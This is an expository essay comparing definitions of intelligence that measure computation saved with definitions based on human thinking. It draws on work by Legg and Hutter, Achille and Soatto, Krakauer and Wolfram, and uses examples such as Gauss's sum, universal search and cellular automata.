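# What intelligence is: definitions based on finding shortcuts and definitions based on human thinking

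## Two families of definition

Intelligence is the ability, or set of abilities, that people use to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, biologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists have spent some seventy years trying to build it into machines. They have not agreed on a definition. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2018 survey that found hundreds. Many of the best-known definitions fall into two families. Shortcut definitions measure intelligence by how much computation, time or search a system saves in reaching an answer. Human-centred definitions take human behaviour, abilities or thought processes as the standard. The choice between them affects whether people can expect to understand advanced AI, because a machine could be very good at saving steps and still reach its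 answers in a way no person would think of.

A sum from school arithmetic shows the difference. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in order takes 99 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2, with n = 100, gives the same answer, 5,050, with one addition, one multiplication and one division. It works because the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on). According to legend, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss came up with the trick as a schoolboy in the 1780s. Brian Hayes gathered over a hundred versions of the story for *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (American Scientist, 2006). He found that the earliest account, from 1856, mentions neither the numbers 1 to 100 nor the method.

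Most people would call the formula the more intelligent solution, but it is harder to say why. The right answer alone can hardly be the reason, because a patient pupil with a pencil also gets it. The reason might be the steps saved, which increase with the length of the list because the formula takes three operations even for the numbers up to a million. Or it might be the insight that the numbers pair off. A pocket calculator programmed with the formula gets the right answer and saves the steps without that insight.

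Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force. An algorithm is a list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. Brute force is the algorithm of trying candidates one after another until one passes a check. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, propose measuring intelligent behaviour by the rate of success per unit of time or computation. They use the name "savants" for systems that get everything right by exhaustive search and learn nothing they can reuse.

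Shortcut definitions differ on whether the intelligence belongs to the person who finds the shortcut or to the algorithm that uses it. On Yampolskiy's main definition, the intelligence in the calculator belongs to whoever devised the formula, although he allows that an efficient algorithm may itself show intelligence in a narrow domain. Finding the shortcut also takes time. Hayes points out that a pupil with a computer would need at least as long to write and check the clever program as the plain one that adds the numbers in order. The shortcut may therefore save no time on a single sum of 100 numbers.

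Human-centred definitions differ in which aspect of a person they use as the standard. Some use behaviour, and the best known of these is the Turing test, in which a judge reads written replies and tries to tell a computer from a person. By that standard, instantly answering 5,050 when asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 might count against a machine, because a convincing imitation of a schoolchild would take longer and sometimes get the sum wrong.

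Others define intelligence by abilities. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which scores machines by the fraction of ordinary human jobs they can do acceptably, regardless of how they do them. Wang describes an awkward result of defining AI by problems that only the human mind can solve. Once a program solves one, that problem no longer counts, so AI becomes whatever nobody has done yet.

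The strictest version is based on the process of thought. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *What Is AI?* gives the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early program, the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon wanted more than correct solutions, so they compared the order and timing of the program's reasoning steps with those of people working on the same problems. The Gauss story suits this approach because Hayes found three methods that authors have attributed to the boy. He may have folded the list in half, written it out twice in opposite directions and halved the total, or multiplied the average, 50½, by 100. The methods are arithmetically equivalent and take nearly the same number of steps, so the differences matter only to someone interested in the reasoning.

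Legg and Hutter's (2007) influential definition belongs to neither family. *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and later turns this into a formula. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts. Its inner workings don't matter, so it gets no credit for resembling a human. It gets none for computing efficiently either, and AIXI, the perfect agent by this measure, could not run on any computer. Legg and Hutter do agree that trying a vast number of solutions until one works may take little intelligence, and they value fast learning. But they measure speed by how soon the agent starts to succeed, and don't count the computing it does between actions. Ray Kurzweil's definition, which they list among the alternatives, does include efficiency, since it describes intelligence as the best use of limited resources,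 including time, to achieve goals.

### Three meanings of "shortcut"

In a shortcut definition, a shortcut is a way of reaching the correct answer in fewer steps than the direct method. The formula for the sum qualifies because it is right for every n. Machine-learning researchers often use "shortcut" to mean nearly the opposite.

Suppose a pupil has seen only the totals for 10, 100 and 1,000, which are 55, 5,050 and 500,500. The pupil might decide that the answer is half the last number, written twice. This rule also works for 10,000, but for 20 it gives 1,010 instead of 210. A superficial cue is a feature that predicts the right answer on familiar cases but fails on others. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call reliance on such cues "shortcut learning". Their examples include image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around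 them. Animals also rely on such cues. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because their colour vision is poor.

Relying on a superficial cue also saves effort, sometimes more than a sound method would. So saving effort is evidence of intelligence only if the answers stay correct on unfamiliar cases, which ordinary tests often leave out.

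The computer scientist Nello Cristianini uses "shortcut" in a third sense in his book *The Shortcut* (2023), subtitled *Why Intelligent Machines Do Not Think Like Us*. He means the shortcut engineers took when they built intelligent behaviour from data, without a theory of thought. Early researchers had hoped to work out the principles of language or vision and then program them. When that failed, as he recounts in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they used statistical methods to find patterns in large collections of examples. Translation programs of that period consisted mostly of huge memorised tables matching phrases in one language to phrases in another.

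Engineers then took two more shortcuts, which he describes in the essay *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (2023). They took their examples from the web instead of paying people to produce them, and they inferred what users wanted from their clicks. He said in AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023) that it was enough to know what to do without knowing why.

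All this saved the engineers labour, but it did not necessarily save computation, because the machines needed enormous amounts of data. A machine trained this way may learn a sound method or a superficial cue. Cristianini defines intelligence as the ability to behave effectively in new situations, which he finds in plants, ant colonies and software. Despite the title of his book, this is not a shortcut definition, and it is close to Legg and Hutter's.

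Wang argues that if intelligence is a set of principles, anyone who builds it into a machine must first understand those principles, and the machine will stay comprehensible even where it outperforms people. In Cristianini's history, the builders of modern AI went ahead without first understanding such principles. He mentions AlphaGo, which in 2016 could beat its creators at the board game Go in ways they could not explain.

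### Counting steps

Shortcut definitions use a few measures from computer science. The simplest way to avoid work is a lookup table, which lists every possible input with its answer. A table of the sums from 1 up to n, for every n to 100, has 100 rows, and reading off a row takes fewer steps than using the formula. But the table takes up storage, and someone or something has to fill it in beforehand. A table for multiplying any two numbers below 1,000 needs a million rows, and one for any two numbers below ten billion needs 10²⁰.

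Brute force needs almost no storage but can take a long time. To find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,051, one can try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can write down (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97 straight away. Yampolskiy thinks people underrate brute force, since it is the simplest algorithm to invent and still gives exact answers to very hard problems. Its weakness is that the work grows very quickly with the length of the solution, so that going from a three-digit lock to a ten-digit one raises the number of settings from 1,000 to ten billion. Achille and Soatto describe the general case as a search that takes time exponential in the length of the solution.

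The work needed to solve a problem grows exponentially if each unit added to the problem's size multiplies the work by a constant factor, as in 2ⁿ. It grows polynomially if it follows a fixed power of the size, as in n². Computer scientists usually call an algorithm "efficient" only if its number of steps stays under some polynomial limit.

| Problem size n | Steps if work grows as n² | Steps if work grows as 2ⁿ |
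|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, the exponential method takes about 13 days for size 50 and some 40 trillion years for size 100. The same contrast appears in the schoolroom sum. If the size of the problem is the number of digits in n, adding the list in order is exponential, because each extra digit means ten times as many additions. The formula always takes three operations, though each takes a little longer with longer numbers.

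Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given output, regardless of how long that program takes to run. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself.

A short description can still be slow to use. Yampolskiy borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The largest prime known at the time was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits, and a program can print it quickly from that expression. "The first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" is nearly as short and also specifies exactly one number, but nobody had a comparably fast method that was sure to find it. A definition of intelligence based on brevity may therefore rank two systems differently from one based on speed.

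### What a definition can be judged by

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a similar problem with the word "probability" around 1950. He argued that when scientists replace a loose everyday word with an exact one, the replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. He wanted the new concept to be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Wang applies these requirements to intelligence, and Chen (2026) uses them to compare six definitions of it in *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

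Requiring a definition to fit ordinary usage rules out absurd cases. Time over 100 metres is exact and easy to measure, as Chen remarks, but nobody would accept it as a definition of intelligence. A definition can depart somewhat from usage if this produces a better concept, as it did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Ordinary usage gives mixed support to shortcut definitions. Wang observes that people do not usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by going through every possibility, which supports these definitions. He also observes that most people do not call a sorting program intelligent, which counts against them, because a good sorting program saves an enormous number of steps.

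A definition should also apply to animals and machines without making it trivial to decide whether they are intelligent. Wang requires that a definition apply to an ordinary human being and not exclude everything else in advance. Definitions that require a humanlike process meet this standard least well. Russell and Norvig remark in *What Is AI?* that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

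But a definition that drops the human standard needs another measure of success. Legg and Hutter note that if the measure were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) therefore requires a definition to be selective as well as not human-centred. Ordinary usage may also lean towards the human standard. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that more people would call dogs, whales or monkeys intelligent than worms or bacteria.

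Intelligence is hard to measure under either kind of definition. Counting the steps a shortcut saves requires a baseline, and the obvious one may be artificial. When Hayes tried to add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, he kept noticing patterns, such as the units digits adding up to 45 in every block of ten, and he doubts that anyone without a computer would perform 99 separate additions. Tests modelled on human abilities are hard to apply to other species. Wolfram, in *Defining intelligence*, recalls that by the middle of the twentieth century unrecognised cues could often explain what had looked like abstract thought in animals. Legg and Hutter admit that no one can compute their measure exactly, but reply that a definition is different from a test. If "random" meant only "passes this set of tests", they argue, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them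 all.

In his own inquiry, Carnap concluded that "probability" had been used for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Chen hopes to avoid such a split for intelligence, so that the word means the same in "she is more intelligent than he is" as in a comparison of two AI systems. Wang thinks the split has already happened, because research programmes built on different definitions have different goals, and progress towards one need not be progress towards another.

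## Definitions that measure intelligence by the computation it saves

### Success with no price on computation

In Legg and Hutter's formula, computation costs nothing, which makes it a useful starting point for the definitions that do count it. In slightly simplified notation, an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ in the set E.

The agent, π, is a rule that Legg and Hutter define as taking everything the agent has seen and done so far and giving its next action, or the probabilities of several possible actions. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward. Rewards represent the goal, so a chess environment might give a reward for a win. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate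 and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's description length in bits. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, and each extra bit of description halves it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

The weights are meant to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter's example is the question of what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Both answers fit the four numbers, but only 10 is marked correct on intelligence tests. Because simple environments have the largest weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average. An agent also needs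 to do well in many different environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

The formula has no term for computing time, so two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second over each choice and the other a billion years. Legg and Hutter left it out on purpose, calling limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. If every possible machine has limited resources, they argue, the definition need not mention the limits. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also say nobody would call a rat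 with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They accept that a gigantic lookup table could get a high score, an example philosophers have long used to object to judging intelligence by behaviour. Fast learning does raise the score, and it is also central to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition.

In *What is intelligence?*, Omohundro (2011) defines intelligence as the "ability to solve problems using limited resources". He includes the limit because many tasks that seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation.

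The two views often agree about systems that run on computers people can build. No finite machine can search through everything, so one that succeeds in many environments must be saving computation somewhere. The views disagree about systems that succeed equally often but use different amounts of computation. Legg and Hutter rank such systems equal and treat efficiency as a separate goal for engineers, whereas a shortcut definition ranks the system that uses less computation higher. The rat example does not settle this disagreement, because brain size is a poor measure of how much computation goes into an answer.

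### A universal solver

Shortcut definitions have a theoretical basis in Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff's work on a universal solver, a single program that can solve any problem that some other program can solve, provided there is a way to check the answer. Proving a theorem meets this condition because a computer can check each line of a proposed proof. Levin published the idea of a universal solver in 1973.

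The universal solver runs every possible program side by side and checks whatever they produce. It cannot give them all equal time, because there are infinitely many of them. Instead, a program that is ℓ bits long gets a share of 1/2^ℓ of the running time. Suppose that one of these programs, A, is the best solver for the problem. By the time A has had the steps it needs, the universal solver has taken 2^ℓ(A) times as many steps in total. Achille and Soatto restate the result as

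T(U) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T(A),

where T(U) is the time the universal solver needs, T(A) is the time A would need by itself, and ℓ(A) is A's description length. Their own version of the theorem includes a further constant for the cost of running one program inside another.

The factor 2^ℓ(A) depends on the solver, not on the size of the problem, so as problems get larger, the universal solver's running time grows only in proportion to the time the best solver needs. If a process is computationally irreducible, no solver, including the universal one, can in general find its outcome faster than by running the process.

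The drawback is the size of the factor. If the shortest program for A is 40 bits long, the factor is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The universal solver might then need 35 years to find and run a solver that takes a thousandth of a second by itself. A 40-bit program is only five typed characters long, and for a program of 100 characters, the factor has 241 digits.

Solomonoff realised that experience can shrink the factor. Programs that solved past problems often have parts in common. If the solver gives a frequent part a short name, every program containing it gets shorter, including programs for problems the solver has never seen. Achille and Soatto compare this to mathematicians naming a series of steps that recurs in proofs, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The name also makes them more likely to try those steps again. If experience cuts the description of A from 40 bits to 10, the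 factor drops from 1.1 trillion to 1,024, and the search takes about one second instead of 35 years, although A itself runs no faster.

### Information as speed

Achille and Soatto extend this theory to language models. These models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they choose each step partly at random, which makes it hard to say how long they take. Suppose a lock opens only for one string of 20 binary digits. Trying every string takes up to 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. A machine could instead guess the first ten digits at random and then try all 1,024 possibilities for the rest. A successful run takes at most 1,024 attempts, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful run by its probability and call the result "proper time". In this example the proper time is 1,024 × 1,024, or 2²⁰, so guessing is no faster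 than trying every string.

Their main theorem follows in a few lines. Let h be the chain of steps that solves the problem and T(h) its length. If the model produces h with probability 2^(−ℓ(h)), the proper time is T(h) × 2^ℓ(h), which has the same form as Levin and Solomonoff's bound. After training on some data D, the model produces h with a higher probability, 2^(−ℓ(h|D)). Dividing the time before training by the time after it cancels T(h) and leaves

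speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

The exponent is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. This is the information that the data and the solution share, and it equals the logarithm of the speed-up. In the example of program A, experience shortened the description by 30 bits, so the speed-up was 2³⁰, or just over a billion. Likewise, a prompt with ten bits of relevant advice makes the search about 1,024 times faster, which cuts a ten-hour search to 35 seconds.

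Achille and Soatto say that the theorem follows by simple algebra once proper time is defined, so its value depends on how well proper time measures work. They show that an ordinary computer can find the solution in at most about twice the proper time if it divides its effort among many unfinished attempts. Generating one complete answer after another until one passes the check can take far longer, because a few attempts may run almost forever. They conclude that a language model is not an optimal solver by itself but can become part of one if a search program controls it.

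The speed-up leaves out the computation used for learning. If a model trains for months and then saves an hour, the speed-up reflects only the hour saved. That is reasonable if the model goes on to solve millions of problems, just as working out a formula for 1 + 2 + … + n is worthwhile if you have many such lists to add.

The theory also assumes that there is a way to check the answers, a restriction Achille and Soatto call "admittedly narrow". This is true of proofs and of programs that must pass a set of tests, but not of a doctor's prognosis, which nobody can check at the time. The doctor needs past cases to tell a likely outcome from an unlikely one, so learning improves accuracy as well as speed. Legg and Hutter's agents are in the same position, because they start out without knowing which environment they are in and have to learn about it however fast they compute.

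### Solving problems without learning

With a reliable check and unlimited time, a system has no need to learn anything. Achille and Soatto's example is chess. A program that works through all possible continuations will eventually find the best move, and training only helps it find the move sooner. They prove that a system must learn at least as many bits as the logarithm of its speed-up. For a problem that takes 2⁴⁰ steps without learning, the minimum depends on the time limit:

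| Time limit in steps | Bits the system must have learned |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 30 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 10 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 0 |

Each doubling of the time limit lets the system get by with one bit less. With 2⁴⁰ steps it can be a complete "savant".

Achille and Soatto expect that models could move in this direction as they grow. At first, a larger model stores more information and solves more problems. Once it can solve all of them within the time limit, any extra time reduces how much information it needs to store. A graph of accuracy against size would not show this, because accuracy stays perfect. To prevent it, they propose subtracting from the model's reward a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the time it takes. Many developers of reasoning models already penalise long chains of reasoning, often to save money,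 and Achille and Soatto think this also improves what the models learn.

This is a theoretical prediction, and the curve illustrating it does not come from an experiment. The proof shows that learning becomes unnecessary, not that a real model would stop learning. Complete savants are impossible for most hard problems. If a solution takes 300 bits to describe, brute force needs about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A partial savant is more realistic. It would get the same score as another system while knowing less and trying more possible solutions.

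### Search efficiency in living things

Biologists can calculate a similar ratio for organisms, including those without a brain. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure intelligence as search efficiency. (This is the biologist Michael Levin, not Leonid Levin, who devised universal search.) They divide the resources a blind random search would use by the resources the organism's own search uses, then take the base-10 logarithm. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means its search uses a tenth of the resources. They drew on Newell and Simon, who wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search".

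To calculate the score, a researcher has to specify the possible states, the moves between them, and the resources each move uses. They must also specify which moves are physically impossible, how to tell a good state from a bad one, and how far ahead the organism can look. The random search has to obey the same restrictions as the organism, or the comparison is unfair.

The simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food. To travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, a cell moving at random would need roughly 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds. That is 150 to 200 times faster, which gives a score of 2.2 to 2.3.

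The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* does something more surprising. It can regrow a lost head. In a solution of barium chloride, most worms lose their heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new ones that tolerate the chemical. Some 2,700 genes change their activity in the process. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance depends on the right change in just ten of them. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. If each of 100,000 stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to get through them all. The worms' 37 days therefore give a score of about 21. (One sentence of the paper puts the saving at ten-billion-fold, but its own figures give about 10²¹.)

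The flatworm's score depends heavily on the assumptions. If five genes were enough, the score would be about 9. If a billion different combinations of ten genes would work, it would be about 12. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that the measure is only as good as its random baseline. They consider theirs conservative because the worm has many more than 2,700 genes to choose from. They also see it as an advantage that researchers must state such assumptions to use the measure. The amoeba's score is less sensitive to assumptions because it comes from measured speeds. A different formula for the random walk lowers it only to about 1.9 or 2.

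The score also depends on the length of the task. An amoeba that travels twice as far takes twice as long, but a random walk takes four times as long, so the score rises by 0.3 although the cell is no more intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to place amoebas, flatworms and the brains of vertebrates on a single scale, but the gap between the scores of 2 and 21 may reflect the difference between the two problems more than any difference between the two organisms.

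As with trained models, the ratio doesn't count what it took to acquire the method. The amoeba inherits its ability to follow the signal, which took its ancestors a very long time to evolve. Chis-Ciure and Levin also don't claim that a high score amounts to thinking in the full sense. Their critics reserve that for systems that can represent the world and be wrong about it.

### Making hard problems easy

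David Krakauer, who became president of the Santa Fe Institute for the study of complex systems in 2015, also starts from random search. In an interview that year for Nautilus' *Ingenious*, he used the example of a Rubik's Cube. Someone who turns the faces at random will solve it eventually, though it would take many lifetimes, and Krakauer calls this ignorance. He calls it stupidity to turn only one face, which will never solve the cube because it keeps returning to the same four positions. He defines intelligence as having rules that guarantee a solution within a certain number of moves.

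More generally, he defines intelligence as "making hard problems easy". He applies this to athletes as well as mathematicians, because a skier makes a steep descent look effortless, and he sees no reason to exclude birds in flight. He says that if one also counts the energy neurons use, the parts of the brain that control movement are arguably more intelligent than the frontal cortex.

Ten years later he set a stricter standard, under which saving steps is not enough for intelligence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes intelligence from capability, the ability to do a task. A calculator is capable, and its many methods save a great deal of work, but it cannot notice that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose.

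The calculator has no way to use coarse-graining or analogy. Coarse-graining means replacing many details with a few summary quantities that still predict what matters. An engineer can predict how water will flow from quantities such as its mass and pressure, without following each molecule. Intelligent beings form such summaries in their heads and apply them to new problems by analogy. For instance, physicists have found that gravity, electric forces and sound all follow the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Krakauer and colleagues describe explaining more and more with a modest number of ideas as doing "more with less", and call it "more with more" if the number of ideas has to keep growing as well.

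By this standard, a fixed set of rules for solving the Rubik's Cube is a capability, and a bird's flight may be one too. The stricter account also draws on features of human thought. Krakauer and colleagues think people can typically pass on intelligent solutions in a few words. They describe experiments in which monkeys and people learned which symbols belonged together. The right pairs depended on a context that nobody had pointed out. Through trial and error, both monkeys and people developed a pattern of activity that represented this context in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. But people could also acquire the pattern within minutes from a spoken explanation.

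Krakauer and colleagues argue that language models show capability at best. Much of their case concerns "emergence", which AI researchers often use to mean abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Such a jump does not show how the model gets its answers, and some jumps disappear when researchers use a finer measure of success. Some abilities also proved unreliable when researchers changed the task, as one would expect if the model relied on memorised examples or superficial cues. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the models that they contain compact summaries used for many purposes.

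Krakauer and colleagues found mixed internal evidence. OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board, which looks like coarse-graining. But another study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model used the representation to predict legal moves. They also quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who reported "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. As evidence on the other side, they mention language models that could predict how various mathematical systems would develop over time, although they had been trained on language.

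The argument from complexity is weaker than it looks, because a complex low-level description of a language model doesn't rule out a simple high-level one. A neuron-by-neuron description of a person's thinking would also be massively complex, yet Krakauer and colleagues place human intelligence at a higher level, in concepts that people can use without knowing anything about neurons.

Their verdict also dates from September 2025 and relies on studies of still older models. Models have become far more capable since then, but that alone does not show that they are intelligent, because Krakauer and colleagues already expected them to outdo people at many tasks, as calculators do at arithmetic. On their account, even a proof that mathematicians had sought for a century would be evidence of intelligence only if the model had reached it through a few ideas that it could use again elsewhere, rather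 than by working through an enormous number of cases.

A model that reorganised its internal representations after a single explanation, as people did in the experiments with symbols, would also count against them. Achille and Soatto cite earlier experiments that point in that direction, in which models learned simple mathematical functions from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters. However, those models still learned from examples, not from an explanation.

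### Many facts or few ideas

Achille and Soatto, like Krakauer and colleagues, regard intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but the two groups differ sharply on how much an intelligent system should store. Achille and Soatto prove that the speed-up from learning has an upper limit, set by the complexity of whatever generates the data. If past and future problems come independently from the same source, past problems can help only by revealing something about that source. If the source can be described in 20 bits, the system can learn at most 20 useful bits about it, so the speed-up can never exceed 2²⁰, or about a million, however much data the system sees. The largest speed-ups are therefore possible in a complex world, because in a simple one a system would soon have nothing left to learn.

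Achille and Soatto think that, in the world people write about, further learning keeps saving computation. According to Hilberg's law, the information that a text shares with its continuation keeps growing as both get longer. For natural language, doubling the length raises it by about 74%. Achille and Soatto explain this with a model in which there are infinitely many fixed facts. Some, like the colour of the sky, come up all the time, while others, like one man's house number, hardly ever do. The more of the rare facts a system remembers, the more often it can avoid a search. In mathematics, the facts would be theorems. If Hilberg's law stopped holding for larger amounts of text, the benefit of further learning would level off.

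Achille and Soatto also recommend storing whole procedures. A model that often needs the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, could learn the steps and go through them each time. A tool or an internal circuit that does the whole transform at once would be faster. They compare this to computer chips. A small set of basic instructions is enough for any computation, but extra instructions for common jobs can make a chip faster at those jobs, though they require more hardware.

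This sounds much like "more with more". Krakauer and colleagues write that a gifted mathematician is not just "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", but a model with thousands of built-in tools resembles one. Achille and Soatto deny that they are recommending rote memorisation. A theorem or a built-in procedure condenses many steps into one, and the system can reuse it. Presumably both sides would credit a system for learning the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They would disagree about whether its ten-thousandth specialised procedure made it more intelligent or only more capable.

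People who solve the Rubik's Cube face the same choice. Beginners usually learn a handful of move sequences and need 100 moves or more. Many competitive solvers memorise 78 sequences for the last layer alone and finish in about 60 moves. The competitive solver is more intelligent if we measure intelligence by moves or seconds, but arguably less intelligent if we measure it by how much someone achieves with how few rules.

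The disagreement partly depends on whether answers can be checked. Achille and Soatto imagine an animal that remembers how fast a feather falls instead of working it out from the laws of physics. This rule is quick and accurate enough for everyday life, but in a vacuum, where a feather falls as fast as a stone, it becomes a superficial cue and gives the wrong answer. Trying a wrong rule wastes only a little time if a system can check its answers, but a system that can't needs rules it can trust in unfamiliar cases, and a compact general law is usually safer. Achille and Soatto largely accept this. They endorse the standard advice to store as little as possible about particular examples for ordinary prediction from past data, and recommend the opposite only for problems whose answers can be checked.

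Resource limits also matter. Achille and Soatto observe that adding parameters to a language model is fairly easy, whereas long chains of reasoning are slow and use a lot of computation. That favours storing more and reasoning less. Krakauer and colleagues instead have in mind a species with limited mental resources, whose members have to teach one another with words, symbols and drawings. A few simple ideas suit such a species well.

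If Krakauer and colleagues are right about what intelligence is, an intelligent AI should be fairly easy to understand, because it would work with a small number of ideas that it could put into words. An AI that nobody could understand might be extremely capable, but Krakauer and colleagues would hesitate to call it intelligent. Achille and Soatto agree that simple machines are easier for people to analyse, but they expect the demand for speed to push AI towards ever larger collections of specialised tools and procedures. People might understand any one of these without understanding how the whole system works.

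## Which computations can and cannot be shortened

If intelligence means finding shortcuts, it can help only where shortcuts exist. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many processes are computationally irreducible, which means that in general the fastest way to learn their outcome is to run them.

Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that sets the colour of every cell in the next row. Each new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram recalls running them on a computer in 1981. He expected simple rules to produce simple patterns, but rule 30 produced a complex one.

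### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Suppose the top row, row 0, has a single black cell. Filling in the pattern down to row 1,000 takes about a million updates, but there is a much faster way to find the colour of one cell.

After two steps, the only black cells are two places to the left and two places to the right of the starting point. After four steps they are four places away, and the pattern holds for every power of two. A single jump of 512 places to either side can therefore replace 512 steps. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps can replace all 1,000 steps. Each jump can go left or right, so they lead to 2⁶ = 64 different places, which are the black cells of row 1,000.

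Binary numbers make the check very short. Every second cell in the row is white, and the others are numbered from the left, starting with 0. Cell k is black if k is a sum of some of the six jumps, which means that every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of 1,000 (1111101000), and white otherwise. Cell 40 (0000101000) is black and cell 20 (0000010100) is white. The check takes about ten comparisons for row 1,000 and about twenty for row one million, compared with a trillion updates for row one million.

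Under Rule 30, a cell turns black if only the upper-left cell is black, or if the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a centre column that looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about that column, including how much work it takes to find its nth cell. At the time, nobody had found a method like the one for Rule 90 or proved that none exists.

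Even so, parts of Rule 30 are easy to predict. The first two cells at the left edge of every row are black from row 1 on, and the third is white from row 2 on. The fourth alternates and is white in even-numbered rows, so it is white in row one million. Wolfram calls such predictable parts "pockets of computational reducibility". He holds that every irreducible process has infinitely many of them and that science consists largely of finding them. Rule 30 does have infinitely many, because each diagonal line of cells parallel to the left edge eventually repeats. But the length of the repeating part can double from one diagonal to the next, so the repetition is little help in predicting the middle of the pattern.

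Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find such pockets by itself. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to predict the bottom half of each pattern from the top half. It predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and small errors there soon made everything below them wrong. The experiment is weak evidence about what AI can do, since the network was tiny by current standards. Wolfram also noticed sudden improvements during training and could not rule out more.

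### Wolfram's general principle

Wolfram argues that all intelligence is limited because of what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He holds that almost all processes above a low threshold perform equally sophisticated computations, whether in a brain, an AI or the weather. If so, anyone trying to predict a complicated process is no more sophisticated than the process itself and cannot expect to find its result in fewer steps. He concludes that AI will never be able to "solve" science.

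Mathematicians have complained that the principle is too vague to prove or refute, because it does not define which processes count as simple. The argument also has a gap, because two systems that can compute the same things may need very different numbers of steps. Many very simple systems have been proved able to carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row, but this does not show that they need the same number of steps. For example, if two pupils with equally sophisticated brains add up the numbers from 1 to 100, the one who uses the formula needs far fewer steps than the one who adds them one by one.

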